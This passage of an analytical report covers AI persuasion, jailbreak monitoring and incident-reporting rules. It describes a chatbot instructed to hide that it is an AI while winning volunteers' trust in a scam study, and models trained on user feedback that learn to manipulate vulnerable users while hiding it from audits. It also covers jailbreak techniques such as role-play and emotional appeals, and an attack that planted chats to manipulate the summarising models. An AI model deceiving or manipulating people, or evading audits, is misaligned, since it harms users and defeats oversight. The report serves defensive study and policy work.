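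The researchers then tested whether a chatbot could win trust as well as a person. Over seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a chatbot built mainly on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructing the model to hide that it was an AI was enough to overcome its training to admit it. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The chatbot persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the chatbot.

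The result is striking, but the test was very small. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that professional scammers would probably do better. The humans and the chatbot also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred the chatbot's suggestion. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing savings.

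Some volunteers described the chatbot as a good listener, and one called it "almost addictive". Users of companion apps might say the same. This warmth also makes the scam hard to filter. Three popular safety filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, because a scammer's friendly messages look like anyone else's.

In this case, the technique fairly clearly started with human criminals rather than companion apps, and researchers then taught it to the AI. The compounds trained workers with scripts and detailed playbooks, and one survivor described lessons in giving the target "emotional value". Gressel and colleagues based the chatbot's personality and its plan for each day on those playbooks and on victims' chats.

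### Political persuasion

Much larger experiments have measured how well AI changes people's political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 issues. Models told only to be persuasive moved people about 8.3 percentage points towards the model's position, while those told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which rely more on values and empathy, did worse than the simple instruction.

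Some of the models' factual claims were false, and changes to training or instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, increased persuasion by less than one point.

Getting people to act seems to work differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of a few minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, including stirring emotion, warning of future regret and moving from small commitments to larger ones. Giving facts about the issue raised the share least, by 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies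 raised it most, by 23.7.

Emotional tactics like those in the companion apps may therefore be more useful for prompting action than for changing opinions. But the differences were modest, signing a petition takes little effort, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The researchers took their strategies from existing research on persuasion, so the results don't show whether campaigners are learning from companion apps.

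All these people were in a paid study and had agreed to talk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot working arguments into everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general assistant and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

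After five weeks, only a third of the covert campaign group had seen the assistant mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small shift. The researchers estimated that it moved an imagined vote by about one percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero. A single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and the imagined vote by 21 points.

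That comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about two fifths of the effect remained a month later. If the effect on basic income faded as quickly, it would still be about four times as large as the covert campaign's.

The main difficulty for political persuaders is getting people into a conversation. Companion apps already have willing users who talk at length, which could make them valuable to someone with a political aim. But a companion that talks mostly about feelings might have even fewer natural openings to discuss economic policy than a general assistant, and one that kept raising the subject would be easier to notice. Scammers have an easier task because they can spend weeks building a friendship and wait to mention money until the victim trusts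 them.

### Copied, learnt from human writing or produced by training

None of these studies traces a tactic from a companion app or a social game to a scam or a political campaign. Most of the tactics they describe are older than the apps. Long before Replika, people made each other feel guilty for leaving, and fraudsters courted victims for money. The tactics also lack the distinctive wording that made DAN and other shared jailbreaks traceable. Someone may have copied a tactic without leaving a trace, but the evidence can be explained without assuming that.

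A likelier source is human writing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that the text used to train language models, such as novels, contains examples of manipulation that a model can imitate. The companion apps' replies that pretended to restrain the user fit this explanation, because they described the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. A model trained on a lot of such writing could play a possessive lover even if no one designed it to.

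A model can learn to write these replies by imitation, but that does not explain why PolyBuzz gave them more than four times as often as Chai. Differences between characters might account for some of the gap, and training for engagement might account for more, because it rewards whatever keeps people talking.

Williams and Carroll (2024) provide the best experimental evidence for this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models to win approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learnt to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learnt to identify those users and behaved properly with the rest, so an ordinary audit could easily miss the manipulation. However, the users were simulated, and approval is not quite the same as time spent in an app.

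At least one companion company has optimised for engagement on real people. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai used data from its users' conversations to score possible replies and reject those with low scores. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back. People may have kept talking because the stories were better; the gains alone don't establish the cause. When De Freitas and colleagues tested Chai about two years later, it had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. This suggests that engagement training doesn't fully explain such farewells, although Chai may have changed its methods by then.

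In the 2025 political experiments, by comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues trained openly available models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but this made no reliable difference. They then used a second model to choose, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind, which added 2.3 points. Selecting replies by their predicted effect worked better than training on successful examples, even though it only used replies the models could already write.

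The evidence therefore best supports the view that models learn many persuasive tactics from human writing, and that training or selection for engagement can make them use the effective ones more often. This remains an inference for any particular app. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the farewells resulted from optimisation, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of training.

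If this is right, the same tactic could appear in a companion app and a more serious product without anyone copying it. A customer-service chatbot rewarded for preventing cancellations might learn to make customers feel guilty for leaving. Companion apps could still give early warning, because they show what such rewards may encourage. A developer could test whether training for engagement produces the tactic by giving the same character to two versions of a model, only one of them trained that way, and comparing their responses to a few hundred goodbyes.

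## Watching forums and play logs for early warning

Companion apps, games and hobbyist forums can give early warning only if somebody looks at what people write there. Some of it is public, but much of the rest is in private conversations. Players object strongly when a company starts checking those, as OpenAI and a small game studio learnt in 2021.

### AI Dungeon's private stories

AI Dungeon is a text adventure made by the company Latitude. The player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. In July 2020 Latitude began using OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that in April 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI detected players getting the game to write sexual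 scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

Latitude gives a slightly different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to players. It says it learnt in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that Latitude itself raised the matter with OpenAI. It then had to either use OpenAI's filters, which would have blocked ordinary fantasy violence, or quickly build its own, which it did. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude began a test on 26 April without telling players.

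Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set off a warning. The software also banned some people by mistake. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported that Latitude's staff would read flagged stories to improve the filter, enforce the rules and comply with the law. Many players used the game to write private erotic stories about adults. They were furious, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. They also learnt that a security flaw had left every story in the game open to the public. One player downloaded several hundred thousand stories and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000.

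Some of the banned players had not asked for the offending text. The data Latitude had used to adapt the model contained such material, and Latitude says OpenAI's original model had the same problem, so the game sometimes wrote it unprompted. Prohibited text in a play log therefore does not necessarily point to a new technique, because a model can produce it without any trick by the player.

Checking the stories also led to a leak in May 2021, when about 100 excerpts appeared on the forum 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* attributes the leak to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude says it did not know that OpenAI was sharing players' stories.

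Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, it arranged that same month for its own models to answer any request that set off OpenAI's filter. Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, nobody moderates unpublished single-player stories. The software writes several possible replies and drops any that cross a narrow set of limits, without penalizing the player.

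WIRED reported that players noticed in the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and posted about it online. That was about a year before OpenAI's monitoring system detected the problem. Someone reading the public posts could have raised the alarm without opening any private stories. The case is only indirect evidence about early warning, though, because OpenAI was looking for forbidden content, not new techniques.

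### What a forum monitor finds

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that kind of reading. Their software searched Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums between January and May 2025, filtered posts by keyword, and then used a language model to judge whether they were relevant to attacks on AI. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts: 85 from Discord (42.9%), 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub, 15 from the security forums and none from X.

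The researchers rewrote each prompt in 71 ways, for example by adding an emotional appeal, a role-play or a simple code, and tested the rewrites on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of these attempts, 2.0% produced harmful content. The models refused 52.9% of the time and gave an ambiguous answer in most other cases. Emotional appeals succeeded most often, at 4.9%, and role-play succeeded 3.5% of the time. Prompts from Discord succeeded somewhat more often than those from GitHub.

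Only 12 of the 71 rewritings (16.9%) succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. This agrees with the earlier evidence that copying a jailbreak from one product to another has become unreliable. The researchers later give 16.9% as the share of successful prompts that transferred, which is a different claim. The first claim is probably the correct one, since 12 out of 71 is 16.9%.

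The success rates are also confusing. Gasmi and colleagues report that 11.3% of low-risk prompts and 16.9% of moderate-risk prompts succeeded. Every prompt was in one of these two groups, so the overall rate should lie between those figures, but the reported overall rate is 2.0%. The researchers don't explain the difference. However, the higher figures are based on 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the total, and there were nine models, so the researchers may have counted a rewritten prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine. If so, both sets of figures could be correct, and the lower one is more relevant to a company that runs one model.

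No prompt reached the high-risk group, which began at 67 out of 100. The highest score was 47. Gasmi and colleagues conclude that people keep the most dangerous techniques in private or criminal forums. That may be true, but this result is poor evidence for it, because the researchers moved the boundaries after seeing the scores. The top group originally began at 40 and would have included some of the prompts. They raised that boundary because prompts scoring between 42 and 47 had worked less often than those scoring between 34 and 41.

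The scoring is also poorly suited to early warning. It gives equal weight to a prompt's potential harm, sophistication and popularity, so a simple trick that few people have tried, as DAN was on its first day, will score low on two of the three.

The study collected just 198 prompts over five months, too few to reveal much about rare techniques. It also can't show that forums give early warning. The researchers designed their system to retest prompts for up to 180 days but had not yet done so, and they did not check whether any prompt later turned up in an attack. The delay of about three weeks that Shen and colleagues measured in 2023 doesn't show early warning either, because it covered only copying among hobbyists.

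Forum monitoring is still attractive because the posts are public and a company can automatically test each prompt on its own model. A useless prompt wastes only a little computing time, and testing it doesn't invade anyone's privacy. But monitoring will miss groups that keep their prompts to themselves, as the users of the "Anarchy" family did.

### Detectors that go out of date

Companies that collect jailbreaks usually do so to train a detector to recognise them in their own traffic. Piet and colleagues measured how quickly such a detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month's data and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

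They then retrained the detector every week, treating its own labels for the previous week's prompts as correct. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, though such retraining can reinforce a detector's mistakes. With false alarms on only 0.1% of ordinary requests, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was not retrained. Having people label every prompt brought no further improvement. But when the initial human labels covered one week instead of a month, the retrained detector could not get its false alarms down to 0.1%.

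These results are probably better than a company would get in practice. About three quarters of the jailbreaks came from a simulation that drew repeatedly from 76 prompts on Jailbreak Chat based on users' votes, so the same few tricks recurred with different harmful questions attached. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to evade it.

The study is also less relevant to games than it looks. The researchers wanted jailbreaks that work with any harmful question, so they removed more than 1,000 FlowGPT prompts, most of them long role-plays written to get one kind of explicit story. Play logs contain many such stories. A detector that performs well on DAN might perform much worse on these role-plays.

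A detector that learns from its own guesses is also weak against new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that tests what a prompt does, regardless of how it looks. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system separates the suspected trick from the request, attaches the trick to ten other harmful requests and tries them on a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of successful attacks from two automated methods that neither system had seen, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%. But it also raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary requests, ten times the rate of the detector's best setting. Because of these false alarms, the researchers doubt it is suitable for retraining a detector automatically, but they think it could help find possible new threats for people to examine.

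### Summaries of millions of chats

The companies that run the models can see far more than any forum shows, but their staff can't read millions of conversations a day, and most users would not want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses its own models to read them instead.

Clio has a model write a short description of each conversation that leaves out personal details. Software then groups descriptions with similar meanings, and another model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. An analyst sees the finished groups, such as requests for Claude to run a Dungeons & Dragons adventure, but not the conversations. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented chats, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations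 cost about $49.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can also trace the results to accounts and read conversations that break the rules, whereas nobody reads individual chats in Clio's general research.

One of the safety searches found a large group of conversations, from many accounts, that used the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into explicit role-play. Anthropic removed the accounts. It says it acted because the accounts were working together, and that it doesn't usually ban people for a single explicit conversation. Clio also led Anthropic to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Victims of stolen keys often can't see this trade because they don't keep logs.

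These cases show that grouping chats can expose coordinated use that looks minor in any single chat. Some of the prompts would also have evaded a search for matching words. But Tamkin and colleagues don't report that the role-play prompt later appeared in a more serious attack, so Anthropic caught misuse but may not have gotten a warning of anything else.

Anthropic used Clio to help check its ordinary safety filters, which had trouble with fiction. The filters often wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, but flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treat the low figures as a sign that the filters were missing concerning content. However, they relied on another Claude model to decide what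 counted as concerning, and a novelist might disagree with its judgement and consider even 31% too high.

By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the researchers saw only categories and percentages from about 250,000 conversations per study. Anthropic shared most of the categories that described misuse, but altered or removed those that described how users had got round its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories in each study. Anthropic also passes misuse categories to its safeguards team.

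None of the three groups was studying jailbreaks. One was looking at how people feel when they use Claude. Methods of evasion turned up anyway, which suggests that a company could notice them during ordinary research, although Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the methods were new to it.

### Ten real cases among ten million

Even an excellent detector has difficulty with a rare technique. In an invented example, people have 10 million chats with a model each day, and ten of them contain a new technique. The company's detector catches 99% of the chats that use the technique and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others, which is close to the best result Piet and colleagues obtained.

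The detector will flag about ten real cases and about 10,000 harmless chats. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is therefore about 0.1%. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, the company needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to find the ten real cases, and they will read 10,000 strangers' harmless conversations to do it. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could raise a false alarm on no more than one harmless chat in a million.

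The company can do much better by checking whether a pattern is spreading. Suppose its software sorts the false alarms into 2,000 groups of similar chats, each producing about five alarms a day. The new technique appears in 10 chats on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday. Staff investigate only groups with more than 20 alarms in a day, so they investigate the technique's group on Wednesday, when it has about 40. If the harmless groups vary only by chance, any one of them will pass 20 alarms in a day only about once in 17 years across all the groups combined.

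A new Dungeons & Dragons book might cause a false alarm by prompting thousands of people to ask about the same monsters in one weekend. An employee who reads a few of those chats can dismiss the whole group at once. Counting accounts instead of chats would also stop one obsessive player from setting off a warning.

The drawback is a delay, since about 70 chats have used the technique by the end of Wednesday. The delay grows if the detector often misses new attacks. The retrained detector that Piet and colleagues tested caught as little as 10% of unfamiliar attacks. At that rate, Wednesday's 40 chats would produce four alarms. If the technique kept doubling, its group would not pass 20 until Saturday, when 320 chats used it. A company could avoid relying on a detector by grouping all its traffic, as Clio does with the samples it analyses. At Clio's 2024 price, that would cost nearly $5,000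 a day for 10 million chats.

Counting works best on tricks that hobbyists pass around. A technique that never spreads will not trigger a warning, because a thief who keeps it to himself stays below the threshold even if he uses it ten times a day. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case.

### Arguments for and against monitoring

AI companies already screen conversations for harmful requests. Searching the same traffic for new techniques is also useful, because only the company that runs a model can see a pattern repeated across thousands of accounts. Its detectors also need recent examples to keep working. And when players find a weakness in the model during a game, the company can fix it before someone uses it against a bank.

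That last benefit is still mostly unproven. Neither Anthropic nor Gasmi and colleagues report spotting a technique in a low-stakes product before it caused harm elsewhere. The published evidence so far shows that monitoring can find tricks but not that it finds them in time, though companies may have examples that they keep private.

The number of false alarms is a strong argument against having people check chats one by one, but a weaker argument against monitoring in general, because a company can group the alarms and test them automatically. In the invented example, suppose a second system tried out every suspected trick and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the harmless ones. The 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100 a day, which one person could read. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a harmless chat that confuses one system is more likely than average to confuse another.

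Privacy is harder to deal with. The AI Dungeon leak came from a person whose job was to make the system safer. Automatic summaries let fewer people see private text, but they can leak it too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio. They planted chats that manipulated the models writing the summaries, and recovered the illness from up to 65% of invented medical conversations. When they named an illness, they were nearly always right. They had to know the patient's age, gender and at least one symptom beforehand, and the attack worked less often when the system analysed more chats.

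Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Imperial College London later audited the data that Anthropic shared with outside researchers, and Anthropic reported that the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations and then reads the published results. The attack could also undermine early warning, because someone who can control what a summary reveals might be able to keep a jailbreak out of it. The researchers did not test this.

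Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one conversation can change the published results, would protect users more reliably. *Urania* (2025) presents a system like Clio with this guarantee. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, so it is weaker for a person who has many. Such systems work well for publishing statistics but are less suited to early warning. They protect people by hiding anything that only a few conversations contain, so they would tend to hide a new technique when it first appears, which is when a safety team most wants to find it.

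A more practical protection would be to keep the trick and delete the story. The second system built by Piet and colleagues already separates a jailbreak from the request attached to it, so a company could store only the jailbreak. This would work well for something like DAN, but badly for a long romance in which the story itself persuades the model.

Monitoring may also discourage harmless fiction, because players who expect a stranger to read their stories may write more cautiously or stop. One AI Dungeon player who had written more than a million words with the game told WIRED that it had let her explore parts of her mind she had not known about. But a company can search for techniques without judging the stories or punishing their writers. AI Dungeon's current policy goes further and restricts only what the model writes. Anthropic says it does not automatically ban anyone because of a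 Clio group.

But a company can't promise to ignore everything else it sees. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the chats described violent scenarios. OpenAI told the Canadian government that staff had reviewed and banned the account, but had not seen the credible and imminent planning that would have led them to contact the police.

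*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI for not notifying the authorities. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) covers other lawsuits, which claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. Whatever the courts decide, the case gives every AI company a reason to report more people. Few people who write violent scenes are planning violence, so more reporting will also mean that the police question more innocent writers. Before a game studio starts reading logs to find jailbreaks, it should decide how it will respond to apparent threats and tell its players.

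Finally, people who dislike monitoring can run an open model at home if they have a good enough computer, and no company will see the conversation. Businesses can move too. Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, first sent the flagged requests to its own models and then changed its main supplier. After each move, OpenAI could no longer see activity that had worried it.

The loss matters less than it seems, because someone who moves to an unfiltered model no longer needs to invent ways around a filter. The people most likely to produce useful jailbreaks are those who still want the strongest commercial models, and many role-players have paid for stolen access to these when they could have used an open model. The provider can still see those users, at least as traffic from a victim's account. Losing sight of the skilled hobbyists who now share their discoveries in public would be more worrying.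 If companies used forums mainly to identify and ban these hobbyists, more groups would probably ask their members to stop posting, as the Anarchy users did.

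## What laws and platform rules ask of games and other low-stakes products

Suppose a player discovers that a certain kind of story makes a video-game character ignore its rules. She posts a clip, nobody gets hurt, and the studio fixes the character that afternoon. The studio rents its model from a large AI company that also serves banks. None of the main EU or US rules on AI incidents would require the player, the studio or the AI company to report the jailbreak, so the companies would have to decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

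These rules mostly ask for reports after serious harm. The table gives the main ones, with the state laws as enacted in 2025.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | The model's maker, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
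| California, SB 53 | The model's developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | The model's developer, to the state | A safety incident | 72 hours, starting in January 2027 |
| California, SB 243 | A companion chatbot's operator, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | None, as the report is annual | Yearly from July 2027 |

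Platforms ask for even less. Fortnite lets players report an AI character but doesn't require them to.

### Games under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates most systems according to what people use them for. The European Commission lists AI-enabled video games and spam filters as examples of minimal risk, and says the Act introduces no rules for that category. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts games in the same group but adds that they may have to meet transparency obligations.

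According to the law firm Cobalt, those obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm, advises studios to make clear which characters are AI, because players already meet humans and bots in the same game and find it increasingly hard to tell them apart. Game Industry Library (2026) criticises the official guidance for leaving studios unsure which of their systems the rules cover. Even where the rules apply, labelling a character such as Darth Vader as AI does not give regulators information about how players trick it.

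The Act's bans apply even to products in the minimal-risk category. Since February 2025 they have prohibited harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, so a companion app that manipulated lonely users could break the law. But the bans don't require anyone to report manipulative tactics.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. High-risk systems include software that scores people for credit, sorts job applications or helps keep a power grid safe. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health and significant disruption of critical infrastructure, according to 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025).

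The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the first aim of this duty as creating an "early warning system" for authorities. The system could warn them about a second accident after the first has been reported, but it would not pick up the player's jailbreak, because a game isn't a high-risk system and nobody has been harmed.

A bank's chatbot may also fall outside this duty. Bundesnetzagentur lists customer service chatbots, along with games and spam filters, as applications that present no particular risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk uses also do not include agents that make payments. If a trick from a game spread to such agents and emptied their owners' wallets, Article 73 might still not apply. The Act's high-risk category therefore leaves out some systems whose failure can cost people a lot of money.

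The high-risk rules have also been postponed. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as lifts have until August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponed duties as those in Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment may not formally postpone it. This probably matters little in practice, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III.

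The makers of the largest general-purpose models already have separate duties. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from them, evaluate their models, order corrections and impose fines. They too must report incidents only when there has been serious harm, but they must also assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose, whether or not an incident has occurred. A game jailbreak that exposed a dangerous general weakness could be evidence for that assessment, so the company might have to study it but would not have to file an incident report.

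### American laws and voluntary practices

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful models. Most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. But they must also report a model that deceives them to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California has therefore accepted that some events are worth reporting before anyone gets hurt. In a jailbreak, however, a person deceives the model.

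New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers less time to report. It also focuses on very severe harm, so it would probably not cover the player's jailbreak either.

Some states have laws specifically for companion chatbots, aimed mainly at preventing suicide. California's SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. New York requires a similar procedure and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Neither law requires operators to report jailbreaks or tactics that keep users talking.

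SB 243 exempts a video-game bot that can only talk about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A jailbreak could put that exemption in doubt. A player led a character in Where Winds Meet through a sex scene, which suggests the character could discuss sex even if its makers didn't want it to. If a court agreed, the studio would have to follow the law's rules for companion chatbots, but it still wouldn't have to report how the jailbreak worked.

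NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary federal advice, mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents. It recommends that they notify the government of incidents, coordinate with anyone affected and share information publicly. But it defines an incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. This excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, because somebody is directing the model in both cases, and it would also exclude the theft from Grok's wallet.

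### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has acted on a jailbreak report that no law required. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos.

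The order barring foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison, who was running a script to detect the shutoff, lost access to Fable less than five hours after the order arrived.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later said the directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that officials feared more broadly that people could use the most advanced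 models to automate sophisticated cyberattacks or speed up work on biological weapons.

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour and left the other safeguards working. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new model releases. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a transparent and fair process.

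Anthropic reported after further tests that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product restored. Still, it was right to test whether the jailbreak gave an attacker anything new.

Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Moussouris argues in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that asking a model to fix code and test the repair is ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She calls the resulting code scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic calls it a demonstration of an exploit.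 Both descriptions may be accurate, because a good way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop.

Moussouris compares the order to a 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The change was supposed to restrict intrusion software, but its broad wording also covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She spent years helping negotiate exemptions for them.

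Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. CyberScoop also quoted Senator Warner, who pointed to the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic and asked whether national security was the real motive. An earlier Axios article, which Willison quotes, gave some support to that suspicion. In it, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix". An anonymous remark can't establish the motive, but outsiders had little to check it against because there was no published standard for such decisions.

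The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. MeriTalk reported that the organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. Axios noted that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out, which had been the purpose of the order.

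Anthropic added a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It admits that the classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Fable redirects these requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would have a downside for defenders, but wrong if she meant that nobody could block it. In July, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

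Anthropic also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the government about them. This comes closer than any of the laws to covering a jailbreak that has harmed no one, but it is one company's promise, and the company decides which jailbreaks are significant.

The case also shows a risk of making all jailbreaks reportable. A studio that reported one and then went 18 days without the model that runs its game would regret having looked for it, and other studios would decide not to look.

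### Grading a jailbreak before acting on it

When the order arrived, AI companies and governments had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has one for vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It is developing the scale with partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

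An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
4. How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the assessor stops and records CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor might raise it, for example, if nobody can fix the problem soon.

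Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon report would probably score zero as well, since much weaker models could do the same things. That score would suit Anthropic, which created the scale, and this is a good reason for somebody else to do the scoring. But the government would have had to explain why it disagreed, which would have been better than a letter with no details.

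The scale would be useful for games because it ignores where someone found a jailbreak. Getting Darth Vader to swear would score zero. If the player's story also made the model write new kinds of attack code on the first try, it could score highly on all four questions, particularly the last, because the player has already posted the story online.

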